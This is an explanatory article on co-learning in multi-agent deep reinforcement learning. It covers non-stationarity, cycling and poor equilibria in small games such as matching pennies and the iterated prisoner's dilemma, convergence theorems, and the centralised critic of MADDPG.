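# Co-learning in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning

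## What it means for agents and opponents to learn together

Co-learning is training in which two or more agents in the same environment update their policies (their rules for choosing actions) during the same run. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards while their actions affect one another. In deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, a neural network represents each agent's policy. The agents may be rivals, partners or something in between. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers et al., 2017) calls any other agent an "opponent", friendly or not, as does much of the literature.

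Suppose two simulated players each have their own network with random starting weights. They play a few thousand episodes (an episode is one complete game), and neither network changes during play. A learning algorithm then uses each player's record of observations, moves and rewards to adjust that player's weights towards whatever earned more. Both networks are updated at the same time, so when the players meet again, each faces a slightly different opponent from the one it has just adapted to. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, using batches of 4,000 episodes. They mention self-driving cars as a real case, where a new policy is periodically trained on a fleet's data and then sent out to the cars.

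### The vocabulary

The standard model of a shared environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the actions $a$ of all the agents. For example, when one drone chases another, the state is their positions and speeds, each drone's action is its choice of thrust, and a capture earns the pursuer a reward of +1 and the evader −1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. If each drone sees only what its own camera shows, the game is partially observable. With a single agent, the model is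 a Markov decision process, the setting for which researchers designed most reinforcement learning algorithms.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. For example, with the pursuer close behind, the evader might turn left with probability 0.7. The network's weights $\theta$ determine these probabilities. The return $R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ is the sum of an agent's rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted. At $\gamma = 0.96$, a reward fifty steps away is multiplied by about 0.13. One can also read the discount as a 4% chance that the game ends after each step, which gives an average length of 25 steps.

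Write $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ for player 1's expected return. It depends on both players' weights, and player 1 controls only its own.

Policy gradient methods climb this function directly. They estimate the gradient as

$$\nabla_{\theta} V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards. Each action becomes more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. If sharp left turns led to escapes and right turns to captures, the update moves probability from right to left.

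Returns from whole episodes are noisy, so actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. The update to the policy network, called the actor, uses the advantage $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which measures how much better the result was than the critic predicted. Suppose the critic predicts a return of −0.5 for the evader, and a sharp turn takes the evader to a state with a predicted return of +0.1. With no immediate reward, the advantage is about 0.6, and the update makes the turn more likely.

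A replay buffer is a store of past steps (observation, action, reward, next observation) from which training draws random batches. Each chase takes a lot of compute to simulate, and the buffer lets training use it for many updates. Random sampling also keeps neighbouring steps, which are very similar, from all landing in the same batch. The policy gradient above can't use a replay buffer without modification, because its formula assumes data from the current policy. Methods based on Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action, can use old data, but the stored steps become outdated as the opponent learns.

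A naive learner, or independent learner, follows the gradient of its own return and treats everyone else as scenery. In the notation of Foerster and colleagues, player 1's update is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

with step size $\delta$, and player 2 does the same with its own return. What this leaves out shows up in the transition function that player 1 experiences. With two players it is

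$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2).$$

From player 1's point of view, the opponent's policy is part of the environment, so the environment is non-stationary: it changes as the opponent learns. For example, when an evader learns a new dodge, the pursuer's old manoeuvre stops working even though the physics of flight hasn't changed. The usual convergence conditions for single-agent learning don't cover non-stationarity, and existing guarantees for several learners hold only in restricted kinds of game.

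Naive learning, in which agents ignore each other, can still work well. Albrecht et al. tested it on an 11-by-11 grid where two agents had to collect two items, one of which needed both agents at once. Naive Q-learning learned faster than a central controller that chose for both agents, since each naive agent had 6 actions to explore and the controller had 36 combinations. Both approaches ended at the best joint plan, which takes 13 steps. The agents' interests largely coincided in this task, which is about the most favorable case for naive learning.

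Theorists usually judge the outcome of training against a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Researchers can test for this by training each agent in turn with ordinary reinforcement learning while the others keep their original policies. If any agent's return rises, the policies were not in equilibrium. An equilibrium can still be a poor result. For example, two players might each pick A or B and receive 10 apiece if they match and nothing otherwise. Both picking A and both picking B are equilibria, but so is each tossing a fair coin, which gives them only 5 apiece on average.

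### Two small games

Much of the research on co-learning uses games small enough to solve by hand, so that a complicated environment doesn't obscure failures in training.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 gets +1 and player 2 gets −1; if they differ, the signs swap. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Its only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is for both to show heads half the time. If player 1 instead shows heads 60% of the time, player 2 does best by always showing tails, and then player 1 would do better by showing tails too.

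The prisoner's dilemma is general-sum, meaning that the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Each player cooperates or defects, and the payoffs Foerster and colleagues use are these (player 1's first):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, a player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating (0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, −2 instead of −3 if the other defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in a single round. It gives each player −2, though both would get −1 if they cooperated.

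Repetition changes this, because a player can now respond to the other's earlier moves. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat with a discount of 0.96, cooperating throughout gives −1 a round, a discounted total of −25. Defecting throughout gives 0 in the first round and −2 in each later round, a total of −48, and defecting every other round gives about −37. Cooperation is the best reply here, and it remains so for any discount above one half. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium at −1 a round. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at −2 a round, since cooperating alone against a constant defector only turns −2 into −3. Infinitely many other equilibria exist, and the rules of the game don't single one out, so where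 a pair of learners ends up depends on how they learn.

Tit-for-tat is an example of a memory-one policy, which depends only on the previous round. Five probabilities describe such a policy: the chance of cooperating in the opening round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a learner's probabilities can take any values between 0 and 1. The restriction to memory-one policies is less limiting than it might seem, because Press and Dyson proved that a player with a good memory-one strategy can effectively force the whole game to be played as memory-one.

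It also makes the mathematics exact. If the players cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$ after the last round, the next round is CC with probability $pq$, CD with probability $p(1-q)$, and so on. Put these numbers in a 4-by-4 matrix $P$, one row for each possible previous round, and player 1's return is

$$V^1 = p_0^{\top} (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r^1,$$

where $p_0$ holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round and $r^1 = (-1, -3, 0, -2)$. Researchers can differentiate this without simulating a single round, and so separate the flaws of a learning rule from the noise of sampling. They need sampling and larger networks once they move the dilemma into a grid world such as the Coin Game.

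Payoffs vary between papers. Some later ones give 3 to each player for mutual cooperation, 0 to a lone cooperator, 5 to a lone defector and 1 to each player for mutual defection. The textbook by Albrecht et al. uses −1, −5, 0 and −3 in the same order. The outcomes rank the same way in every version but the gaps differ, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Against a cooperator, for instance, defecting earns one point more than cooperating under the payoffs in the table and two more under the 3, 0, 5, 1 version.

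### Who updates, and when

The simplest schedule updates both networks after every batch, so every episode trains both sides. This is co-learning in the full sense. When the two roles are interchangeable, as in chess, one network can play both sides and learn from both players' experience, which speeds up learning. This literal form of self-play isn't possible in the drone chase, because catching and escaping are different tasks.

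The sides can also take turns. The pursuer trains for a while against a frozen evader, then the evader trains against the frozen pursuer. During each turn, the learner has a single-agent problem with fixed transition probabilities. This is still co-learning because both policies change over the whole run, but each learner's opponent changes only between its turns.

A pursuer that trains only against a scripted evader isn't co-learning. Because the evader's policy never changes, the standard algorithms apply, but the pursuer learns a policy fitted to that one opponent. In matching pennies, a player 1 who trains against an opponent that always plays 60% heads should learn to show heads every time. That earns an average of 0.2 a round against this opponent, but loses every round to one who notices and shows tails.

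Agents can also train against opponents drawn from a pool of their stored past versions. Playing only the current version can be too narrow, as Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program. It trained only against its current self and risked repeating the same moves every game, but the dice varied its play enough to avoid this. Later systems for Go and for simulated bodies that wrestle and run had no dice, so they picked opponents at random from their current and earlier versions.

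Opponent pools are now common in applied work. In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026), one agent learns at a time while the opponent in the simulator stays fixed. After each iteration, the agent with the highest Elo score (a rating computed from results, as in chess) joins the pool, and only the top-ranked few are eligible as opponents. Training stops when the learner no longer improves against any of them. Within an iteration this is not co-learning, because only one network is updated at a time. Across the run, however, the learner's own progress produces each new opponent, so its opponents change as it learns, and it seems fairer to count the method as co-learning.

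A run may well mix schedules, because they fail in different ways. The newest opponent is usually the hardest and pushes the learner to improve, while older ones test whether it can still beat what it used to beat. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a mix in a real version of the chase. Pursuers and evader train in separate loops, each against frozen opponents. Half the episodes use the latest opposing policy, and half draw from a pool in which an opponent gets weight $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the learner's performance score against it on a scale from 0 to 1. An old evader that holds the pursuers to 0.5 therefore comes up 25 times as often as one against which they score 0.9. A side adds a snapshot of itself to its pool once its score against all the stored opponents passes a threshold. Freezing the evader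 during an episode also leaves the pursuers with a purely cooperative problem, which existing team-learning algorithms can handle. Although only one side learns in any episode, the run as a whole is co-learning because both sides improve over its course.

When both sides keep changing, training can go wrong in three ways. First, each update improves the learner against an opponent that has itself just changed, so the gain may be gone by the next batch. Second, training can cycle. In matching pennies, if one player starts to favour heads, the other adjusts to exploit this, the first adjusts in turn, and the pair can circle the 50/50 point without reaching it. Third, training can settle on a poor equilibrium, as it did for the naive learners of Foerster and colleagues, which learned to defect in the IPD whatever had happened the round before.

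## Why independent learners circle or settle badly

Matching pennies is small enough that we can work out by hand what two naive learners do. Let $x = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that player 1 shows heads, so $x$ runs from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). Define $y$ the same way for player 2. The coins match with probability $(1 + xy)/2$, so player 1's expected payoff is $xy$ and player 2's is $-xy$. The equilibrium is (0, 0), where both players show heads half the time.

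### Three ways to take a step

Player 1's gradient is $y$ and player 2's is $-x$. If both update at once with step size $s$, the new values are

$$x' = x + s\,y, \qquad y' = y - s\,x.$$

Suppose player 1 starts at 70% heads ($x = 0.4$), player 2 starts at 50% ($y = 0$), and $s = 0.1$. Player 2 can exploit player 1's bias, so it moves towards tails. Once $y$ is negative, player 1 loses on average by favouring heads, so $x$ starts to fall. Once $x$ is also negative, player 2 does better by moving back towards heads. The pair $(x, y)$ circles the equilibrium clockwise about once every 63 steps.

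The pair also drifts outwards. Square the two updates and add them, and the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + s^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

The squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step, or about 2.7 over 100 steps, so a pair that starts 0.4 from the equilibrium ends up 0.66 away. Near the end of the third lap, player 1 reaches the boundary at $x = 1$, where it always shows heads. Although both players have followed their own gradients correctly throughout, they are now much easier to exploit than when they began.

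A smaller step slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it. Each lap multiplies the distance from the centre by roughly $e^{\pi s}$, which is 1.37 at $s = 0.1$ and 1.03 at $s = 0.01$, though a lap at $s = 0.01$ takes ten times as many steps. The path closes into a circle only with infinitely small steps, and even then it never gets any nearer to the centre.

Now let the players take turns, so that player 2 responds to the $x$ that player 1 has just chosen:

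$$x' = x + s\,y, \qquad y' = y - s\,x'.$$

This small change stops the drift. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 + s\,xy$ now stays constant. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves a more general conservation law for zero-sum games with a payoff of this bilinear form. The pair that starts 0.4 from the equilibrium stays between 0.39 and 0.41 away. Larger steps widen that band, but in this game the path stays bounded for any step size below 2. The pair still doesn't converge. From almost every starting point, it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

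The extragradient method, which dates from 1976, does converge. Each player takes a trial step, looks at the gradient there, then goes back and applies that gradient from the original point:

$$x' = x + s\,(y - s\,x), \qquad y' = y - s\,(x + s\,y).$$

The squared distance now changes by a factor of $1 - s^2 + s^4$, or 0.9901 at $s = 0.1$. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) derived this rate and the ones above on the same $xy$ game in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. They were studying a different kind of co-learning, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to spot them, but the oscillation is the same.

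| Update rule | Squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps (from 0.4, $s = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | × 1.01 | 0.66 |
| Alternating | varies slightly, no trend | 0.39 to 0.41 |
| Extragradient | × 0.9901 | 0.24 |

Extragradient takes two gradient computations per update instead of one, although Gidel and colleagues give a variant that reuses the gradient from the previous trial step. Player 1's trial gradient also depends on where player 2's trial step lands, so both players have to follow the scheme. That's easy when one designer trains both networks, but harder when the agents belong to different people.

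### The rotating part of the gradient

In single-agent learning, the gradient always climbs one function, so the learner can't return to where it started. With two learners, each climbs its own function, and their joint movement need not increase any single function, so they can circle.

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, made this precise. Stack the players' gradients into one vector $\xi$, each player's entry being the gradient of its own loss (its negative payoff) with respect to its own parameters. In matching pennies $\xi = (-y, x)$. Then differentiate $\xi$ with respect to all the parameters, which gives a square matrix $H$. Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part $S = (H + H^\top)/2$ and an antisymmetric part $A = (H - H^\top)/2$. For matching pennies,

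$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = 0, \qquad A = H.$$

With a single objective, $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric, so $A$ is zero. Games with $A = 0$ everywhere are called potential games, and in them simultaneous gradient descent is gradient descent on a single function. The simplest case is two players who share a payoff. This fits the result on Albrecht and colleagues' foraging task, where naive Q-learners with largely shared interests did fine.

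Matching pennies is the opposite extreme, since its gradient dynamics only rotate. Balduzzi and colleagues call games with $S = 0$ Hamiltonian games, after the equations of classical mechanics. The gradient dynamics in these games conserve $\frac{1}{2}\|\xi\|^2$, which plays the role of energy. For matching pennies this energy is $\frac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2)$, so the orbits are circles. A simultaneous update steps along the tangent to the circle and lands just outside it. An extragradient update uses the direction at a point further round the circle, and this direction tilts slightly inwards.

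A zero-sum game is not always Hamiltonian. If player 1's loss is $x^2 + y^2$ and player 2's is $-(x^2 + y^2)$, the game is zero-sum but has no rotation.

Most games mix the two parts, and the mixture can make gradient descent diverge unless the steps are very small. Balduzzi and colleagues tried the losses $\frac{1}{2}x^2 + 10xy$ and $\frac{1}{2}y^2 - 10xy$, which combine a weak pull towards (0, 0) with a strong rotation. Gradient descent converged extremely slowly at a step size of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged fast at 0.1. Each step of size $s$ multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by $1 - 2s + 101s^2$, which is below 1 only for $s$ under about 0.02. Without the rotation, any step size below 2 would have worked. If two agents train stably only at tiny learning rates, this effect may well be the reason.

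Their own remedy, symplectic gradient adjustment, adds $\lambda A^\top \xi$ to the joint gradient. In matching pennies the added term is $\lambda(x, y)$, which pulls the players directly towards the centre. The method needs every player's loss, and it can make a player act against its own interest. They accept this because they aim to find a stable resting point, not to maximise anyone's payoff. Penalising predictable play also stops the circling in matching pennies, as does LOLA, in which a learner takes account of its opponent's next update.

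### Early learning rules

The usual starting point for independent Q-learning is Ming Tan's 1993 work on simulated hunters chasing prey across a grid. Q-learners also circle, and more abruptly than gradient learners, because they switch to whichever action currently has the highest estimated value. Papoudakis and colleagues describe the same cycle in rock-paper-scissors.

For gradient learners, the first thorough analysis came from Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*. It covers all games with two players and two actions each. If player 1 (choosing the row) has payoffs $r_{11}, r_{12}, r_{21}, r_{22}$, and player 2 plays its first action with probability $\beta$, then player 1's gradient is

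$$\beta u - (r_{22} - r_{12}), \qquad u = (r_{11} + r_{22}) - (r_{12} + r_{21}).$$

Player 2 has a matching number $u'$. The number $u$ measures how strongly the other player's choice changes what player 1 wants, and the sign of $u u'$ settles the broad pattern:

- If $u u'$ is negative, the players want opposite things from each other's changes, and away from the walls the strategies move round ellipses. In matching pennies $u = 4$ and $u' = -4$.
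- If $u u'$ is positive, the strategies run off to the edge of the strategy space, usually a corner, and stop at an equilibrium. This happens in the game in which two players get 10 each for matching on A or B, where $u = u' = 20$.
- If either number is zero, the strategies also settle on the edge. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier has $u = u' = 0$. Each player's gradient for cooperating is −1 whatever the other does, so both slide straight to defection.

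In the first case the strategies may never converge, but Singh and colleagues proved that the average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. On an ellipse, the deviations from the centre are a sine and a cosine. These terms and their product all average to zero over a lap, so the average payoff equals the payoff at the centre. If an ellipse extends outside the allowed square, the pair of strategies moves along the boundary until it reaches an ellipse that fits inside. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and players who can see each other's probabilities. The paper only sketches an extension to shrinking finite steps.

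Average payoffs are a weak sort of success, though, because a designer normally deploys the network that training ends with. If training stops at $x = 0.4$, an opponent who always shows tails wins 0.4 a round from that network.

In 2002 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso got the strategies themselves to converge by varying the step size. Under their rule, Win or Learn Fast (WoLF), a player learns slowly while winning and fast while losing. A player is winning if its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its equilibrium strategy would. In the $xy$ game the equilibrium strategy always earns 0, so player 1 is winning whenever $xy$ is positive.

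Take $x = 0$ and $y = 0.4$, and let the slow rate be half the fast one, with very small steps. Player 1 shifts towards heads and starts winning, so it moves slowly. Player 2 is losing, so it moves quickly back to 50/50. By the time it gets there, player 1 has reached $x = 0.4\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.28$. Player 2 then starts to favour tails and win, so the roles swap, and when player 1 is back at 50/50, $y$ has reached −0.2. Every quarter turn shrinks the distance to equilibrium by the same factor, $\sqrt{1/2}$, so a full lap reduces it from 0.4 to 0.1.

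Balduzzi and colleagues note that the convergence guarantee covers games with two players and two actions. WoLF also requires the equilibrium to determine whether a player is winning. The practical version, WoLF-PHC, instead compares the current policy with the average of the player's past policies.

### What the theorems rule out

Several results each show that no learning rule in a particular class converges in every game.

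A learning rule is "uncoupled" if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. Naive learning is uncoupled because each agent follows only its own return. In 2003 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule that looks only at the current strategies reaches equilibrium in all games. In 2006 they gave an uncoupled rule with random moves that does reach approximate equilibria.

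In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied zero-sum games in which both players learn with rules from a large family called Follow the Regularized Leader. Under such a rule, a player chooses the strategy that maximizes what it would have earned so far minus a penalty, which keeps it from committing fully to one action. The family includes versions of gradient ascent and of the multiplicative weights rule, which weights each action exponentially by its past payoff. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, as matching pennies does, almost every path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, even when the players use different penalties.

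The theorem assumes continuous time, so it describes the limit of small steps. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. They converge only when the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomising.

Both results concern games with a finite list of actions. Robots and drones have continuous controls, for which the standard test case is the linear-quadratic game. The state (say, positions and speeds) changes linearly with the players' controls, each player minimizes a cost that is quadratic in the state and its own control, and a policy is a matrix that turns the state into a control. With one player, policy gradient always finds the best policy. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that with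 several players and general-sum costs, policy gradient can fail to reach the equilibrium even when it starts right next to it.

The cause is again in the joint gradient. In these games, every point where it is zero is a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be a saddle, where the dynamics pull the players in along some directions and push them out along others. Learners that start at random near a saddle fail to converge to it with probability 1, however small their steps.

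Mazumdar and colleagues measured how often this happens by drawing 1,000 random two-player games for each of many cost settings, with a two-dimensional state and two parameters per player. Depending on the setting, the equilibrium was a saddle point in between 0% and 25% of the games. They also simulated two such games from starting points within 0.25 of the equilibrium. In both, the players drifted away and settled into a repeating loop, and here even their time-averaged strategies didn't match the equilibrium.

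The 25% comes from small random games, so it isn't an estimate of the rate in real tasks. Still, a simple random search was enough to find the counterexamples, and it's hard to see why richer dynamics and neural network policies would be better behaved.

Zero-sum linear-quadratic games are safer because their structure rules out saddles of this kind. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) shows that when one player leads and the other follows, they converge globally to the equilibrium if the leader uses natural gradient steps (gradient steps rescaled to the geometry of the policies). A pursuit-evasion game between two drones is closer to this case than to the general-sum one.

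The broadest result also covers coupled rules, which can use all players' payoffs in any way. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that in some games, no continuous, deterministic, memoryless rule brings the players to the Nash equilibria from every starting point.

In one two-player game with three actions per player, the equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all strategy pairs is a four-dimensional block with no holes. If a continuous learning rule drew every starting point into the loop, the block would need to have the same basic shape as the loop, including its hole, which is impossible. So under any continuous learning rule, some starting points must end up somewhere else.

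A loop of equilibria is arguably a rare, degenerate case, and the authors agree that this matters. For games without such degeneracies, they construct a rule that does converge. It computes one equilibrium in advance, then moves straight towards it, slowing down as the players run out of ways to improve. But computing an equilibrium is believed to be intractable in general, so the rule is useless as a learning method.

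Settling for approximate equilibria does not help either. In some games, no rule of this kind has the approximate equilibria as its only long-run behaviour, and payoffs drawn at random produce such a game with positive probability. The proof works for an approximation error of up to about 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

This theorem doesn't strictly cover deep reinforcement learning, because sampled gradients are random, and replay buffers and momentum give a learner memory. So it doesn't show that training two networks must fail, but it does rule out a simple deterministic formula that always works.

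### What still converges

Gidel and colleagues showed that under alternating steps in the $xy$ game, the average of the points visited still approaches the equilibrium, at a distance that shrinks like $1/(st)$ after $t$ steps. Under simultaneous steps, the average diverges along with the path.

Bailey and colleagues also prove that a player using alternating gradient steps has bounded regret, whatever the opponent does. Regret is the gap between what the player earned and what a given fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponent moves. Because total regret stays bounded, the average regret per round goes to zero.

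Averages are harder to use with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour. Instead, the learner has to keep old versions of its network and choose among them at random. Outside zero-sum games, low regret guarantees only that average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint patterns of play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example of such an equilibrium in which the players use only strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

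The other positive result is local. In 2022 Giannou and co-workers proved that policy gradient converges to a Nash equilibrium if it starts close enough and the equilibrium is stable in a particular sense, which Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, restate. Write $\phi$ for all the players' parameters together, $v(\phi)$ for their joint policy gradient and $\phi^*$ for the equilibrium. The condition is that, for every $\phi$ near $\phi^*$,

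$$\langle v(\phi),\, \phi - \phi^* \rangle \le -\mu \|\phi - \phi^*\|^2$$

for some positive $\mu$. In words, the joint gradient always has a component pointing back towards the equilibrium, and the component grows with distance. The step sizes must also shrink, but not too fast.

Matching pennies fails this test, as expected, because $v = (y, -x)$ and the product is $xy - yx = 0$, so $v$ never points inwards. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that Follow the Regularized Leader rules can't settle on a partly randomised equilibrium in almost any finite game, even when they start nearby. The local guarantee is therefore mainly useful for equilibria in which everyone plays a definite action, and offers little in games that call for bluffing.

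### Converging to the wrong equilibrium

Circling tends to show up in the learning curves, but when independent learners settle on a poor equilibrium, the curves look fine. Returns level off and neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, yet both earn less than they could. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is the standard case.

Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium the players reach when a game has several. For gradient learners, the answer depends on the starting point. Each stable equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it.

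The stag hunt shows how a good equilibrium can have a small basin. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Suppose a stag is worth 4 to each hunter but takes both to catch, so a hunter who goes for stag alone gets 0. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

Singh and colleagues' formula gives a hunter's gradient for choosing stag as $4\beta - 3$, where $\beta$ is the probability that the other hunter chooses stag. The gradient is positive only if $\beta$ exceeds 0.75. Two hunters that start at 50/50 each have a gradient of −1, so both learn to stop choosing stag and end with a payoff of 3 each. A pair reaches the better outcome, where both choose stag, only if their starting probabilities of choosing it add up to more than 1.5, which is true of one eighth of all starting points.

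Neither hunter is greedy here, and a conflict of interest isn't needed for the problem to arise. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier made the point in 1998 with the climbing game, in which both players always receive the same reward:

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 | Player 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1: action 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1: action 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

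Independent Q-learners begin by exploring at random, so each action's estimated value is roughly its average reward against a random partner. Action 3 has the highest average for both players, so they both choose it and earn 5. Player 1 then learns that action 2 does better against a partner who plays action 3, so it switches and they earn 6. Player 2 then switches to action 2 as well, and they earn 7.

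They stop there because reaching the best outcome, 11, would require both to switch to action 1 at the same moment, and if only one switches, both lose 30. Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that could see which action their partner had taken, and it made little difference.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma the good outcomes are easier to miss still. With the payoffs used earlier, a player's score in a round is −2, minus 1 if it cooperates, plus 2 if the other player does. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability $c$ after player 1 has cooperated and $d$ after player 1 has defected. One more act of cooperation costs player 1 a point now and brings back $2\gamma(c - d)$ in the next round. It pays only if

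$$c - d > \frac{1}{2\gamma},$$

which is about 0.52 at a discount of 0.96. Tit-for-tat has $c - d = 1$, so it makes cooperation worthwhile. An untrained network has $c - d$ near 0, since its output hardly depends on what happened in the last round.

Two newly initialised networks each learn that cooperating lowers its own reward, which is true against its current opponent. As both cooperate less, rounds of mutual cooperation become rare. Policy gradient only adjusts behaviour in situations that come up, so the agents get less practice at reciprocating cooperation, and reciprocation is what would have made cooperation rewarding.

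Even if $c$ and $d$ started as random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap would exceed 0.52 for only about one player in nine, and for both players in about one pair in 76. So it isn't surprising that the naive learners of Foerster and colleagues ended up defecting.

The remedies for circling don't help with this problem, because there is no rotation to remove. Extragradient or WoLF would presumably just take the players to defection more smoothly. Papoudakis and colleagues remark that most earlier methods, including one by Bowling and Veloso, lead to defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

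The local convergence theorem doesn't help either, since it applies only once the learners are near an equilibrium, and that equilibrium can be mutual defection. In 2026, Shcherbinin and colleagues addressed this gap by adding a correction to each agent's gradient that accounts for how that agent's policy changes what the other agent learns. In their tests, plain policy gradient reached mutual cooperation in only 8% of iterated prisoner's dilemma runs.

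They prove that the correction enlarges the region from which the learners are certain to converge to a chosen equilibrium, provided that the correction itself pulls towards that equilibrium when they are near it. Whether it does depends on the game, and the result holds only near the equilibrium. The correction must also fade out once the learners are inside the region. Otherwise it shifts their resting point away from the original equilibrium, by an amount that grows with the correction's strength.

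## The centralised critic and MADDPG, 2017

The learners in the last section had exact gradients, but deep networks have to estimate theirs from samples, which is harder when other agents are learning too. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) showed that stored experience becomes outdated as the other agents' policies change, and that policy gradients become noisier with every extra agent. To address both problems, the paper introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), in which each agent's critic takes the observations and actions of all the agents as input.

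### Stale experience

The steps in an independent learner's replay buffer go out of date because the next state depends on the other agents' policies as well as on the learner's own action. If those policies later change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, then in general

$$P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) \neq P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_1', \dots, \pi_N').$$

Suppose that in matching pennies, player 2 shows heads 70% of the time while player 1 fills its buffer, and then switches to 30%. In the stored data, heads earned player 1 an average of 0.4. Against the current player 2 it earns −0.4, so training on the buffer teaches player 1 to favour heads when tails is now better.

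Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that independent Q-learners without a replay buffer often cope because they can gradually track the other agents. Earlier researchers had therefore kept their buffers short or not used them, which meant they needed more data.

The paper offers two repairs. One stores the other agents' probabilities for the actions they took, and weights each old sample by the current probability divided by the stored one. In the example, a step in which player 2 showed heads gets a weight of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and a step with tails gets 2.33. This brings the average for heads back to −0.4. With several agents the ratios multiply, so a few samples can have very large weights. The other repair gives the network a "fingerprint", a label such as the training iteration, which shows how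 old each sample is and lets the network learn different values for different periods. With these repairs, independent Q-learners could use a replay buffer in StarCraft battles with each unit as a separate agent.

### A fainter signal with more agents

An agent's reward usually depends on what everyone did, so a good action can be followed by a bad result. Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with $N$ agents that each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability. The team earns 1 if every agent chooses 1, and nothing otherwise. From one sample, agent $i$'s gradient estimate is proportional to

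$$R\,(2a_i - 1).$$

Unless all the agents happened to choose 1, $R$ is zero and so is the estimate. The chance that a sample moves the team in the right direction is therefore

$$P\big(\langle \hat\nabla J, \nabla J\rangle > 0\big) = 0.5^N,$$

where $\nabla J$ is the true gradient and $\hat\nabla J$ the estimate. With two agents the chance is one in 4, and with ten it is one in 1,024. The other samples do no harm, but they produce no update.

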